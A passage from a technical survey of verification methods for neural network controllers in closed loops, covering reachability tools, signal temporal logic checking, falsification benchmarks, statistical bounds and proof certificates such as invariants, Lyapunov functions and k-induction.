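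The quadrotor requirement comes closest to nesting one operator inside another. It sets no deadline for reaching the altitude range and no minimum time for staying there. Under the finite-trace semantics explained earlier, "eventually always" is true of a five-second run exactly when the altitude is in the range at the end. Akinwande and colleagues simplify the requirement further, requiring only that the altitude reach the range at some point. The cart-pole benchmark avoids nesting by fixing the settling time at eight seconds.

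None of the benchmarks uses "until" or requires a response whenever some trigger occurs, such as restoring the gap after another driver cuts in. Checking such formulas on reachable sets requires further methods. They may be missing partly because the organisers write requirements in a plain text file. Sasaki and colleagues suggest a standard format like VNN-LIB that would also cover the plant and the control period.

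### Branch and bound over the whole loop

Verifiers for single evaluations owe much of their success to branch and bound, the combination of bounding and splitting described earlier. Akinwande and colleagues extend this method to closed loops with a tool called CLIPPER:

1. Unroll the loop, including the plant, into one graph.
2. Enclose each nonlinear function in the plant's equations between two linear functions, whose slopes the tool can adjust. The plant then has the same form as the network's layers.
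3. Compute a box of possible states for each step. This is fast but discards the links between variables and between steps.
4. Where a box fails the check, compute linear bounds that go back to the initial state and so keep those links.
5. If the result is still inconclusive, split the problem and repeat. The tool can split an undecided neuron or a state variable at any step, including the start.

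The researchers tested CLIPPER on discrete-time versions of 12 instances from nine of the 2025 competition's benchmarks. Four of the requirements fail in discrete time. Three of these, for the single pendulum and two controllers of the cart with a rotating arm, hold in the competition's continuous-time version, so a proof for one version of the plant is not a proof for the other.

CLIPPER verified six of the eight requirements that hold, and CORA verified five. For the four that fail, the researchers counted an instance as solved if a tool finished computing the reachable sets. Counted this way, CLIPPER solved 10 of the 12 instances, CORA 8 and immrax 7. CLIPPER was faster than CORA on cruise control (0.5 seconds against 60) but slower on the standard navigation controller (865 seconds against 265). Neither tool solved the quadrotor in these tests, although CORA and CROWN-Reach both verified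 it in the competition.

CROWN-Reach solved only four instances, but it normally works in continuous time, and the researchers had to change its source code for the test. Otherwise, they used each tool's own settings.

CORA produced the smallest final set on six instances and CLIPPER on two. CLIPPER reports its sets as boxes, which fit badly when the set turns. A box around a square turned by 45 degrees has twice the square's area, and this error can recur at every step. The researchers think this error probably explains CORA's advantage on the unicycle and navigation benchmarks, where the vehicle changes direction.

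CLIPPER never selected a neuron to split on these benchmarks. In the unicycle's controller, only 7 of 500 neurons were undecided in the initial pass, and most of the error came from the plant. In single-evaluation checks, by contrast, undecided ReLUs are the main source of difficulty. With 96 pieces in each case, splitting states in the middle of a run gave final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the initial set, but took 15 to 25 per cent longer.

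A harder test used an emergency braking system whose network processes camera images. A second network generates these images from the distance to the obstacle. Earlier work by Cai, Fan and Bak had divided the possible distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and left 3,868 undecided. CLIPPER proved 1,116 of these safe, but a braking calculation that ignores the network appears to account for 1,105 of them. The method still mostly cannot handle large perception networks.

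### NNV3

NNV, a MATLAB tool from Vanderbilt University, took part in earlier editions of the competition. It uses star sets, which resemble zonotopes but allow any linear inequalities to constrain their factors, where a zonotope only limits each factor to between −1 and 1. A star set can therefore exactly represent the part of a set that lies on one side of a ReLU's bend. NNV supports closed loops with linear and nonlinear plants in discrete or continuous time, and plants that switch between different equations.

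*NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest version of NNV, which mostly adds features for verifying networks on their own rather than in a closed loop. It can verify video classifiers and networks on graphs, and it allows for small errors in a network's weights. With errors of up to 0.2 per cent in one layer of a digit classifier, it verified 69 of 100 images, while an earlier method verified 13. The paper reports no new closed-loop experiment.

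NNV3's results on ACAS Xu still bear on closed loops, because a closed-loop tool has to repeat the network step in every control period. Computing exact sets is slow even for a single evaluation. On 20 instances of Property 3, the exact method verified 8, falsified 3 and ran out of time on 9, and took 58 seconds on average. The approximate method verified 10, falsified 3 and left 7 unknown, and took 0.7 seconds on average.

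For networks too large for either method, NNV3 offers a probabilistic mode. It runs the network on thousands of sampled inputs and computes a set that contains the output for a new input with a probability of at least 99.9 per cent, at a confidence of 99.9 per cent. Checking each of three properties of an object detector took about two minutes. In a closed loop, this guarantee would weaken as the time horizon grows. If each of 50 control periods has a 0.1 per cent chance of an output outside the set, the chance of at least one such output can be as high as 5 per cent. The guarantee also assumes that new inputs come from the same distribution as the samples, but in a closed loop the network's outputs influence its later inputs.

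## How are more complex temporal formulas checked?

For most closed-loop benchmarks, a tool only has to compare each reachable set with one region. Formulas that combine or nest temporal operators are harder to check, because different runs can satisfy them at different times.

For example, with the controller f(x) = −5.5x, the earlier plant turns every state x into −x. The state starts between −0.5 and 0.5 and must be at least −0.1 at step 1 or step 2. In STL, this requirement is F[1,2] (x ≥ −0.1). A run from 0.3 goes to −0.3 and back to 0.3, so it meets the condition at step 2. A run from −0.3 meets it at step 1. Every run satisfies the formula, but some runs fail the condition at step 1 and others fail it at step 2.

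### The formula as a network

The robustness value of an STL formula comes from minimums and maximums, and a ReLU can compute both:

- max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a)
- min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b)

If b is larger than a, the first line adds the difference to a, and otherwise it adds nothing. A network made of such pieces can calculate the robustness value of a trace. It needs no training, because the formula determines all its weights.

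In the example, the margins at the two steps are x₁ + 0.1 and x₂ + 0.1. "Eventually" takes the larger one, which needs a single ReLU:

value = x₁ + 0.1 + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

Replacing x₁ with −x₀ and x₂ with x₀ joins this network to the controller and the plant. The result, −x₀ + 0.1 + ReLU(2x₀), depends only on the starting state. The temporal requirement is now an input-output property, in which X is the interval from −0.5 to 0.5 and Y is the set of positive numbers.

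If a verifier bounds the terms separately, −x₀ lies between −0.5 and 0.5 and the ReLU's output between 0 and 1. These bounds allow a value as low as −0.4, so the verifier returns "unknown". Splitting on the ReLU shows that the value is never below 0.1, because it is 0.1 + x₀ for positive starts and 0.1 − x₀ for negative ones. This split separates the runs that do better at step 2 from those that do better at step 1. A zonotope doesn't need the split here, because it keeps the relation between the two terms and gives the exact range, 0.1 to 0.6.

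Longer formulas need more ReLUs but not many more layers. A minimum over 64 steps takes 63 pairwise comparisons, which fit into six layers if they are arranged as a tree. The earlier requirement that a car's speed settle within 30 seconds and stay settled for a minute takes 1,981 ReLUs, one for each minimum or maximum. This encoding avoids the 10⁶⁴ clauses that multiplying out the formula can produce, but the verifier may have to split on each new ReLU.

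### Experiments with trained plants

Hashemi, Hoxha and colleagues (2023), in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to the Verification of Temporal Logic Properties*, automated this translation for STL formulas with a time limit and linear predicates. Their tool unrolls the closed loop into a network that carries all earlier states forward, because evaluating the formula requires the whole trace, and adds the formula's network at the end. It then uses star sets to compute the range of possible robustness values, either exactly or with a faster approximation. If the entire range is positive, the requirement is proved.

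The star-set method works if the controller is a ReLU network and the plant is either linear or another ReLU network. For nonlinear plants, the researchers therefore trained a network on at least a million simulated steps of 0.1 seconds each. Their main results were:

| System | Steps | Exact range | Time | Approximate range | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two state variables, reach one region and avoid two | 100 | 0.0150 to 0.0161 | 1,167 s | −0.0319 to 0.0256 | 35 s |
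| Three state variables, reach one region and avoid two | 50 | 0.00576 to 0.00581 | 1,903 s | −0.0308 to 0.0136 | 43 s |
| Cruise control, trained plant | 53 | 15.9 to 38.5 | 260 s | 11.7 to 41.7 | 24 s |
| Cruise control, linear plant | 53 | 17.1 to 39.0 | 139 s | 17.1 to 39.0 | 5.5 s |

The approximate version was 11 to 44 times faster, but it could not prove the first two requirements, whose true margins are tiny. Where the plant is a trained network, the proofs apply to that network, and a margin of 0.015 leaves little room for it to differ from the original equations.

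The cruise control formula is a response requirement. Whenever the gap falls below a threshold that depends on the car's speed, it must be at least 2 metres above the threshold again within three steps. However, the proof is almost certainly vacuous, meaning that the formula holds only because the gap never falls below the threshold. The gap starts at 79 metres or more, while the threshold is about 52 metres. In a run with a robustness value of at least 15.9, a gap that fell below the threshold would have to rise to almost 18 metres above it within 0.3 seconds.

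Hashemi and colleagues also measured how the run time depends on the formula. They used a controller and a plant with only eight ReLUs each, and required the state to visit several regions in order, each within its own time window. Proving this took 78 seconds for two regions, 1,955 for three and 2,369 for four, although the number of steps hardly changed. When they moved the last window one step later, some runs violated the formula, and showing this took 1,023 seconds.

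In another test, the state of a linear plant had to stay within a series of shrinking regions over 60 steps. The researchers divided the starting set into 25 pieces. Each piece took between 6 seconds and 53 minutes to check, and all 25 together took more than four hours.

For networks with other activation functions, such as tanh, the same researchers use a bound on how fast the robustness value can change with the starting state. In the two-step example, the value |x₀| + 0.1 changes by at most 1 per unit. If the value at both ends of an interval is larger than the interval's length, the value must be positive everywhere in between. The whole interval has length 1 and the value at its ends is 0.6, so it fails this test. Repeated halving gives eight pieces that all pass.

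This method verified a small tanh system in 90 seconds. For a quadrotor, it took about 40 minutes for most of the 64 pieces and longer for some. It gave no conclusive results for general nonlinear plants, because the computed bounds on the rate of change were too loose.

### "Or" and "eventually" on reachable sets

Tools can also evaluate a formula on reachable sets without turning it into a network. A condition is true of a set if every state in the set meets it, and false if none does. If only some do, its value is "unknown".

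These values can lose information when a formula combines several conditions. Suppose the set is the interval from −0.5 to 0.5, condition A is x < 0.2 and condition B is x > −0.2. Every number meets at least one condition, so "A or B" holds for the whole set. But each condition alone holds for only part of the set, so A and B are both unknown, and a tool that combines only those two values can only return "unknown" for "A or B".

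If both conditions concern the same moment, the tool can treat "A or B" as a single condition, whose region contains the whole reachable set. This doesn't help with "eventually", which is an "or" over different moments. In the two-step example, the reachable set is the interval from −0.5 to 0.5 at both steps, so the tool can't determine whether x ≥ −0.1 holds at either step. The sets don't show that the runs with low values at step 1 are the ones with high values at step 2.

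Splitting the starting set solves the problem, as it did in the earlier arrival check. Two pieces are enough here, one on each side of zero, but a nested formula with long time windows may need many more.

Roehm, Oehlerking and colleagues introduced a logic for reachable sets in *STL Model Checking of Continuous and Hybrid Systems* (2016). Hybrid systems combine continuous motion with sudden changes, such as a switch to another controller. Their method translates an STL formula into conditions on a sequence of reachable sets, which turns a problem in continuous time into one with a finite number of steps. The sets must be computed for the formula's full horizon before the method can start. It returns "false" whenever it can't prove the formula, so a user doesn't know whether the system violates the formula or the sets are too large. For linear systems, *Fully Automated Verification of Linear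 Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) builds on this logic and refines the sets automatically.

### Four truth values

Lercher and Althoff (2024), in *Using Four-Valued Signal Temporal Logic for Incremental Verification of Hybrid Systems*, distinguish two reasons a tool may not have an answer. "Unknown" means the tool has computed the set and found both kinds of states in it. "Inconclusive" means it has not computed the set yet.

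To combine values, the method tries replacing each uncertain one with "false" and with "true". If the result is the same both times, the method uses that result. "Unknown or true" is therefore true, and "inconclusive and false" is false. "Unknown and inconclusive" remains inconclusive, because the missing set might still make the whole formula false.

This lets a tool evaluate the formula while it computes the sets, and stop early. In the paper's introductory example, x starts between −0.5 and 0.5, rises by 0.9 to 1.1 per second and must exceed 1 within five seconds. The sets for the first second are inconclusive. The slowest run passes 1 after about 1.7 seconds, so the sets up to 1.8 seconds prove the requirement, and the tool does not compute the rest.

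Lercher and Althoff tested the method with CORA on a bouncing ball that starts at a height of about 1. One formula requires the height to be below 0.5 at some time after 0.2 seconds, with no deadline. CORA proved it after 0.4 seconds of simulated time. The older method couldn't check this formula because the formula's horizon is infinite.

For another formula, about the ball falling until it nearly touches the ground, the new method returned "unknown" and the older one incorrectly returned "false". The new method proved the formula true after the researchers cut the time step from 0.01 to 0.002 seconds.

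In this logic, "false" means that every run in the computed sets violates the formula. If most runs satisfy the formula and a few violate it, the verdict remains "unknown" however exact the sets are, unless the tool splits them. After a split, the method gives each piece its own verdict and returns "unknown" for the whole system if the pieces disagree. This is more cautious than necessary when the pieces come from dividing the starting set, because each piece then contains real runs and a single "false" piece is enough to refute the requirement.

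In a driving example, a car had to avoid other vehicles for four seconds and at some point enter the right lane and stay there for at least one second. The method needed one second of computed sets to reject a plan to stay in the middle lane, which left more time to verify a lane change. For a genetic oscillator model with nine state variables, the sets were too large to prove a formula that other researchers had already verified. The proof succeeded only after Lercher and Althoff relaxed the formula slightly. None of these systems has a neural controller, but the method needs only a sequence of sets, which closed-loop tools such as CORA also produce for systems with neural controllers.

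*Uncertainty Removal in Verification of Nonlinear Systems against Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) proposes an incremental reachability analysis to remove "unknown" verdicts. Beaudin and colleagues do fewer set computations by searching on sampled runs first, and they keep up to 1,024 starting states that led to violations to test again in later rounds of the search.

Combining requirements causes a different problem when the controller hasn't been chosen yet. Suppose a car has fuel for 10 kilometres and two towns lie 6 kilometres away in opposite directions. The car can reach either town, but not both. Choi, Pant and colleagues (2026), in *Signal Temporal Logic Evaluation and Synthesis Using Deep Reachability Analysis*, point out that the intersection of the sets of starts for "eventually A" and "eventually B" can therefore include starts from which no controller achieves both. They compute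 a separate set for each order of visits, and four places have 24 possible orders. The problem doesn't arise with a fixed, deterministic controller, because each start has only one run.

### Searching for a violation

Falsification searches simulated runs for one that violates the formula. The tool simulates a run, calculates its robustness value and uses the values so far to choose the next starting state or input signal. It stops when a value is negative or it reaches a set limit on time or simulations. Because falsification needs only a simulator, it can handle networks and plants that are far too complex for computing reachable sets.

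The earlier three-step query requires the state to stay between −1 and 1. With the bad controller f(x) = x, a start of 0.1 has a robustness value of 0.59, and a start of 0.2 has a value of 0.18. Because the value falls as the start increases, it makes sense to try larger starts, and 0.25 gives −0.024, a violation.

*ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) compares eight falsification tools. Each tool had ten attempts at each requirement, with at most 1,500 simulations per attempt. In one benchmark, a neural network moves a levitating magnet to a reference position that changes during the run. Whenever the magnet is too far from the reference, it must come back within two seconds and then stay close for one second. The formula for this requirement nests "always" inside "eventually" inside another "always".

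The tolerance is 0.005 plus a percentage of the reference value. In one version of the test, participants chose the shape of the reference signal themselves. In the other, the signal had exactly three constant segments. The table gives the number of successful attempts out of ten, with the average number of simulations they took in brackets:

| Method | Own shape, 3% | Own shape, 4% | Three segments, 3% | Three segments, 4% |
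|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 10 (39) | 0 | 10 (277) | 4 (358) |
| ForeSee | 10 (73) | 9 (326) | 10 (127) | 5 (809) |
| ConBO-LS | 10 (367) | 0 | 10 (76) | 0 |
| GLLMPro | – | – | 10 (158) | 10 (170) |

When violations are common, as in the first column, guidance helps little, and random testing was fastest. With the looser tolerance of 4 per cent, violations are rarer and the choice of method matters more.

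ForeSee is designed to avoid the robustness value's dependence on units. It picks parts of the formula and tries to violate them without comparing their robustness values. GLLMPro uses a language model, GPT-5, to propose inputs based on earlier robustness values. Its prompts kept the original signal names, so the model may have recognised a public benchmark.

A violation is conclusive for the simulated system if an independent replay reproduces it, so the organisers rerun the submitted inputs. They could not confirm some results from FalCAuN, a tool that checks signals only at separate moments and can miss what happens between them.

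A search that finds no violation doesn't prove that none exists. ForeSee's tenth attempt in the second column found no violation, although the other nine did. In another benchmark, a recurrent network must keep the pressure in a steam condenser between 87 and 87.5 for the last five seconds of a run. No tool has found a violation, and whether one exists can't be determined from the competition's results.

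*RampoNN* (Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry, 2025) checks ordinary control software, using a neural network to model the plant and assuming a limit on the network's error. The tool groups the possible sequences of decisions and bounds the robustness value of each group. It then discards the groups that are certain to be safe and searches the rest for an actual violation.

One method turns the formula into a network, as Hashemi and colleagues do, but replaces the ReLUs with polynomials because its developers consider ReLU versions intractable for deep networks. They report that it speeds up the search by up to 98 per cent in tests on a water tank and a car engine.

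### Bounds on the probability of a violation

A tester can put an upper bound on the probability of a violation by drawing simulations independently from a fixed distribution. If n such runs contain no violation, the probability is below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. Runs from a guided search can't be used this way, because each one depends on the results before it.

The magnet benchmark shows how little such a bound can rule out. In the second column, random testing found no violation in ten attempts of 1,500 simulations each. These 15,000 runs imply, with 95 per cent confidence, that fewer than one in 5,000 of the signals the tester generates cause a violation. ForeSee still found violations in nine attempts, after 326 simulations on average.

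Conformal prediction gives a similar guarantee for the robustness value itself. Suppose a tester draws 99 runs and a future run comes from the same distribution. The future run is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100, so the chance that it has the lowest value is at most 1 per cent. The future run's value is therefore at least as high as the smallest of the 99 values with a probability of at least 99 per cent. If that smallest value is positive, the future run satisfies the formula with at least the same probability.

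*pacSTL* (2025) instead uses data to compute reachable sets that contain the system's behaviour with a stated probability and confidence, and then evaluates the STL formula on them. The paper shows that the guarantee for the sets carries over to the formula. If the specification changes, the user can evaluate the new formula on the same sets.

All these guarantees depend on the distribution. Part-X, another method in the 2026 competition, estimates what share of the possible inputs violates a requirement, with bounds at 95 per cent confidence. For the magnet with a tolerance of 3 per cent, the bounds were 48 and 88 per cent when the reference signal changed smoothly between chosen points. With the same network and formula but a signal made of three constant segments, they were 0 and 14 per cent. Neither result predicts how often the magnet would fail with the signals it receives in use.

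Part-X's bounds also depend on a statistical model of how the robustness value varies between simulated inputs, and this model can be wrong. For one requirement on an automatic gearbox, which has no neural network, Part-X found violations in all ten attempts, after 67 simulations on average. Random testing needed 74, which suggests that more than 1 per cent of inputs cause a violation. Part-X nevertheless gave 0 as both its lower and upper bound. Its upper bound of 0 for the steam condenser, in the version with freely chosen input shapes, is therefore weak evidence that the recurrent network is safe.

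## How can a requirement with no time limit be proved?

Suppose the controller f(x) = −0.475x acts on the earlier plant, which turns x into 1.2x + 0.4u. The next state is 1.01x, so the state grows by one per cent per step. Starting from 0.5, it leaves the permitted range between −1 and 1 at step 70. An unrolled query that covers 69 steps from this start finds no violation. A longer query would find this one, but for any number of steps, some controller makes the state grow so slowly that it leaves the range only after the query ends. Unrolling can therefore show that an "always" requirement fails, but in general it can't prove that the requirement holds.

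Unrolling proves an "eventually" requirement if every run reaches the target within the same fixed number of steps. Under the good controller f(x) = −x, for example, every run that starts between −0.5 and 0.5 comes within 0.1 of zero by step 8. If a run has not reached the target by the last unrolled step, the result is inconclusive, because the run may still reach it later. Unrolling also can't prove "always eventually" in general, because that requires the run to reach the target at or after every step, including steps beyond the last one unrolled.

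Proofs of requirements with no time limit rely on certificates. A certificate is a set or function whose conditions concern one step, or a fixed number of steps, from any state the run might be in. If these conditions hold at all those states, they hold throughout the run, however long it lasts.

### Five kinds of certificate

In the following table, g(x) is the state that follows x when the network and the plant act together. For the good controller, g(x) = 0.8x.

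| Certificate | Conditions | Requirement it proves |
|---|---|---|
| Inductive invariant, a set I | Every starting state is in I. Every state in I is safe. If x is in I, then g(x) is in I. | G (safe) |
| k-induction, with a number k | The first k states of every run are safe. After any k safe states in a row, the next state is safe. | G (safe) |
| Barrier function B | B(x) ≤ 0 at every starting state. B(x) > 0 at every unsafe state. If B(x) ≤ 0, then B(g(x)) ≤ 0. | G (safe) |
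| Lyapunov function V | V is 0 at the target and positive elsewhere. V(g(x)) < V(x) except at the target. | F G (near the target), for any distance that counts as near |
| Ranking function R | R(x) ≥ 0 everywhere. If x is not in the goal, then R(g(x)) ≤ R(x) − 1. | F (in the goal) |

The interval from −1 to 1 is an inductive invariant for the good controller, because g maps it to the interval from −0.8 to 0.8. It is not an inductive invariant for f(x) = x, because x = 1 leads to 1.6, which is outside the interval.

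The set of safe states is often not an invariant. Suppose a car can brake at 5 metres per second squared and must keep a gap of at least 5 metres to a car ahead, which moves at constant speed. If the gap is 6 metres and shrinking at 10 metres per second, the car is safe now but can't brake in time. An invariant has to exclude such states. The car needs v²/10 metres to lose a closing speed of v, so a natural candidate for I requires a gap of at least 5 + v²/10 metres, which is 15 metres here.

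A barrier function B describes an invariant by a formula. For the car, B would be 5 + v²/10 minus the gap, and for the one-dimensional plant it could be x² − 1. Barrier functions also work in continuous time, where there is no next step, so a condition on B's rate of change replaces the condition on g.

For the good controller, V(x) = x² is a Lyapunov function, because each step turns x² into 0.64x². Strict decrease proves convergence only if V and g are continuous and the run stays in the region where the decrease was checked. Suppose V(x, y) = x² + 100y², and the check covers only the box where x and y lie between −2 and 2. A step from (0, 1) to (5, 0) lowers V from 100 to 25 but takes the state outside the box, where V may rise. The proof holds for runs that start with V below 4, because all such states lie in the box and V can't rise there.

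x² is not a ranking function, because it falls by less and less as x approaches zero. But if the goal is to come within 0.1 of zero, x² falls by more than 0.0036 at every step outside the goal, so x²/0.0036 is a ranking function. Its value at 0.5 is about 69.4, which guarantees arrival within 69 steps. The run actually needs eight.

### k-induction and the congestion controller

k-induction can prove that a system stays safe when the set of safe states is not invariant, without anyone having to find a smaller set. Suppose the controller outputs −4.25x if x is positive and −6.75x if x is negative. The next state is then −0.5x or −1.5x. The interval from −1 to 1 is not invariant, because −0.8 leads to 1.2. However, the only state that leads to −0.8 is 1.6, which is already unsafe.

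The check succeeds with k = 2 because any two safe states in a row are followed by a third, and every run that starts between −0.5 and 0.5 is safe for its first two states. The interval from −0.5 to 0.75 would have been an invariant, but k-induction works without it. However, the query contains k copies of the loop. The method fails for every k if unreachable states can form safe sequences of any length that are followed by a violation.

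Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021), in *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, applied k-induction to Aurora, the congestion controller described earlier. Their tool alternates between two queries, increasing k until one gives an answer. The first is bounded model checking from the starting states. The second looks for k consecutive steps, from any state, in which the desired event never happens. If no such sequence exists, the event must keep happening.

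Aurora's neural network has 30 inputs and 48 ReLUs. Amir and colleagues proved that Aurora eventually raises its sending rate if network conditions stay excellent. That proof took a few seconds with k = 2. They also proved that Aurora eventually lowers its rate if conditions stay poor, but this needed k = 5 and took about 4.5 hours on a desktop computer. Consecutive inputs share nine of their ten past observations, and the tool uses this overlap to narrow the search.

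These proofs establish more than the original requirements. With k = 2, for example, Aurora raises its rate at least once in any two consecutive steps with excellent conditions. The method therefore works only for liveness properties that hold within some fixed deadline, though the deadline need not be known in advance.

### One step instead of a whole run

Most of the conditions in the table are input-output properties. For an inductive invariant, I is both X and Y, and the function to check is g instead of f. A verifier that receives all of g, instead of only a range of outputs, keeps the connection between x and u. It can split at x = 0, where the controller's ReLUs change slope, and find that the next state is 0.8x on both sides.

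The main objection to temporal specification is that if a one-step check can prove a requirement for all time, existing verifiers can prove it without temporal operators. Li and colleagues take this view of verification in their tutorial on α,β-CROWN. They write that many control problems "reduce to verifying real-valued inequalities over a state domain", and that switching from stability to another property usually changes only a few lines of code.

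In their example, the network, the plant and the Lyapunov function form one computation with two inputs, each between −2 and 2. The verifier must show that the output, V(g(x)) − V(x) + 0.1V(x), is always below 0.000001. Because of the 0.1V(x) term, V must shrink by about a tenth at each step.

The small tolerance is necessary because V doesn't decrease at the target itself, but it allows V to settle at any value up to 0.00001 instead of zero. If V is x², the state may stay as far as 0.003 from its target. This is close enough for most purposes, but it is weaker than convergence.

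### Certificates in the verification competition

Two benchmarks in VNN-COMP 2026 show how well existing verifiers handle such checks. Ladner and colleagues describe cersyve, which covers control tasks with two to six state variables. Each model file combines the plant, the controller, the safety constraints and a neural network that serves as the certificate. The verifier must check two inequalities over the entire bounded state space, one requiring that the states the certificate accepts are safe and the other that the system never leaves those states.

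α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Vibecheck, the runner-up in the competition, solved all 12 instances, verifying six and falsifying six. PyRAT and CORA each missed one. SuperSimple found all six violations but proved nothing, probably because it never splits. The benchmark provides one certificate before and one after fine-tuning for each task, so the even split suggests that fine-tuning repaired the faulty ones.

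The other benchmark, LSNC-ReLU, concerns the stability of a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. Each instance asks whether the Lyapunov condition holds in a ring of states, where V lies between two given values. Four tools returned correct answers for at least some of the 80 instances:

| Tool | Verified | Falsified |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 68 | 12 |
| Vibecheck | 68 | 12 |
| NNV | 0 | 9 |
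| PyRAT | 0 | 8 |

These results support the objection, but only for small systems and a few tools. The LSNC-ReLU model has 275 parameters, and only two tools could prove anything about it. The α,β-CROWN team also proposed the benchmark.

The organisers also simplified the plant. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) describes an earlier version that used the quadrotor's nonlinear equations. Each query covered a random part of the state region. When the controller could observe the full state, this part had half the original range in each dimension, which for six state variables is less than 2 per cent of the volume. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, a small ReLU network trained to imitate the equations replaces them. A proof therefore applies to the imitation, as with the trained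 plants of Hashemi and colleagues.

### What the one-step check leaves open

A failed check doesn't prove that the system violates the requirement. In the k-induction example, the interval from −1 to 1 fails as an invariant even though every run from the permitted starts is safe. The six falsified cersyve instances therefore show that six certificates are invalid, but the controllers may still be safe.

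Researchers also have to find a valid certificate. No algorithm can do this for every system, so they commonly use a loop of learning and checking. A learner proposes a function that meets the conditions on a set of sample states. A verifier then searches all states for a counterexample, which the learner adds to its samples before trying again. *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks* (2020) presents such a method for systems with polynomial equations and reports stronger guarantees or wider coverage than several alternatives on four case studies. It also warns that the loop may need unreasonably many iterations, or never end. Many researchers now train the controller and the certificate together, as for the LSNC benchmarks, so that the result is easier to verify. This doesn't help if the controller already exists and can't be changed.

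Checking can be hard too, because the combined function may be nonlinear even if the network isn't. For example, V(x) = x² makes it quadratic. In the one-dimensional example, |x| would work equally well, and two ReLUs can compute it, so an ordinary verifier could check the condition exactly. For a real plant with sines or products in its equations, there may be no such replacement. Li and colleagues point out that exact solvers for nonlinear formulas scale poorly, while methods based on integer programming or polynomials work only for certain networks and plants. α,β-CROWN, which uses linear bounds, works for a much wider range of functions.

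The objection is weak mainly because the requirement determines which condition to check. With the earlier controller f(x) = −5.5x, x only changes sign at each step. The interval from −1 to 1 is therefore an invariant, and the one-step check for "always between −1 and 1" succeeds. But x² stays the same, so the state never settles, and a check for settling fails. Neither result is useful until someone has decided whether the state only has to stay in range or also has to settle.

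Requirements with deadlines and triggers take more preparation. Suppose that whenever the gap to the car ahead falls below 20 metres, it must be back to at least 20 within ten steps. The current gap and speed don't show how long the gap has been too small, so an engineer can add a counter to the state that increases by one at each step with a gap below 20 and otherwise returns to zero. The requirement then becomes "the counter is never above 10", which an inductive invariant can prove. Because the counter replaces the temporal operator, a mistake in it would be a mistake in the specification. A verifier would not detect this, because it checks only the conditions it is given, not whether they imply the original requirement.

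### Reusing a strategy that is already proved safe

Teuber and colleagues reuse a certificate from control theory instead of searching for a new one. Their method uses differential dynamic logic, a logic for programs that combine computation with physical motion. In this logic, [α]φ means that φ holds after every possible run of the program α. A control system is a program in which the controller chooses an output and the plant then moves according to its differential equations, repeated any number of times. Because the number of repetitions is unlimited, a proof of [α]φ for this program shows that φ holds with no time limit.

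The program initially contains a control envelope, which is a set of permitted choices, in place of the network. In the cruise control example, the following car may always brake fully. If the gap and closing speed meet certain conditions, it may also hold its speed or choose another acceleration. This leaves a network free to choose a comfortable or economical option.

The method then has four steps:

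1. Prove in the theorem prover KeYmaera X that every controller that stays within the envelope is safe. The proof uses an inductive invariant.
2. Derive a formula that states which outputs the envelope permits in each state. An existing method does this automatically.
3. Check with a network verifier that in every state of the invariant, the network's output satisfies this formula.
4. If the check succeeds, the safety proof for the envelope also applies to the network.

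Because the first step covers the differential equations, the final result holds in continuous time.

The tool first replaces the nonlinear conditions in the third step with piecewise linear approximations, then calls a standard verifier. A ReLU network is linear in the region around each counterexample, so the tool can check that region against the exact conditions without encoding the whole network again. For the aircraft networks, a simple conversion could have produced up to 39 trillion ordinary queries. Teuber and colleagues reduced this to about 19,000.

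Their results for level-flying intruders, which an earlier section summarised, cover altitude differences of up to 8,000 feet, climb or descent rates of up to 100 feet per second, and 6 to 40 seconds before a possible near-collision:

| Previous advisory | Verdict | Hours | Counterexample regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | safe | 0.35 | – |
| Do not descend | safe | 0.28 | – |
| Descend at 1,500 feet per minute or more | unsafe | 5.45 | 49,428 |
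| Climb at 1,500 or more | unsafe | 5.18 | 34,658 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 or more | unsafe | 4.05 | 5,360 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 or more | unsafe | 4.89 | 11,323 |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 or more | unsafe | 3.66 | 5,259 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 or more | unsafe | 4.45 | 7,846 |

The long run times for the unsafe networks come from listing every counterexample region. The tool found the first region after 2 to 83 minutes. The number of regions depends on how finely the network's linear pieces divide the inputs, so it doesn't measure danger. For "do not climb", the linear approximation alone produced false alarms, and the proof succeeded only after the exact check removed them.

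In general, a counterexample shows only that the network departs from the envelope. If the envelope is stricter than necessary, some safe networks will also depart from it. Teuber and colleagues therefore also give concrete encounters that end in a near mid-air collision, such as the reversed climb described earlier.

A network trained to steer an airship in changing wind performed very well in tests, but verification showed that it was unsafe in large parts of its input space, because unlikely gusts could make it fail.

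The method needs an envelope and an invariant that someone has already proved. These exist for cruise control and aircraft but not for most other neural network tasks. Teuber and colleagues also report that further case studies are limited because few available neural controllers are safe over an unlimited time.

### Neural networks as proofs

Neural model checking uses a small neural network as a proof certificate for another system, such as a hardware design or similar program with a finite number of states. Researchers introduced the method in 2024 for liveness properties. In *Let a Neural Network Be Your Invariant*, Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues extend it to safety properties and to any LTL formula.

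They first translate the negation of the formula into a Büchi automaton. This is a small machine that reads a trace and can visit certain marked states infinitely often exactly if the trace violates the formula. The automaton runs alongside the system. To prove the formula, the certificate needs an inductive invariant for the pair and a rank for every state in it, which meets two conditions:

- The rank never rises from one step to the next.
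- It falls whenever the automaton leaves a marked state.

The rank can fall only a finite number of times, so no run visits the marked states forever and no trace violates the formula.

For example, suppose a counter increases by one per step, "a" is true while it is below 60, and "b" is true when it equals 60. The requirement is a U b. The certificate's rank is 61 when the counter is at 0 and falls to 1 when the counter reaches 60. If "a" failed too early, the automaton would enter another state and stay there forever. No rank could keep falling in that state, but the invariant excludes it because the counter never causes the automaton to enter it.

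One network computes both parts by assigning a number to each state. The states whose number is at most some threshold form the invariant. A solver chooses the network's integer weights to fit the counterexamples found so far, starting with a linear function and adding neurons if that fails. Another solver then checks the conditions for every possible step. A badly trained network fails this check, so it can't lead to a false proof.

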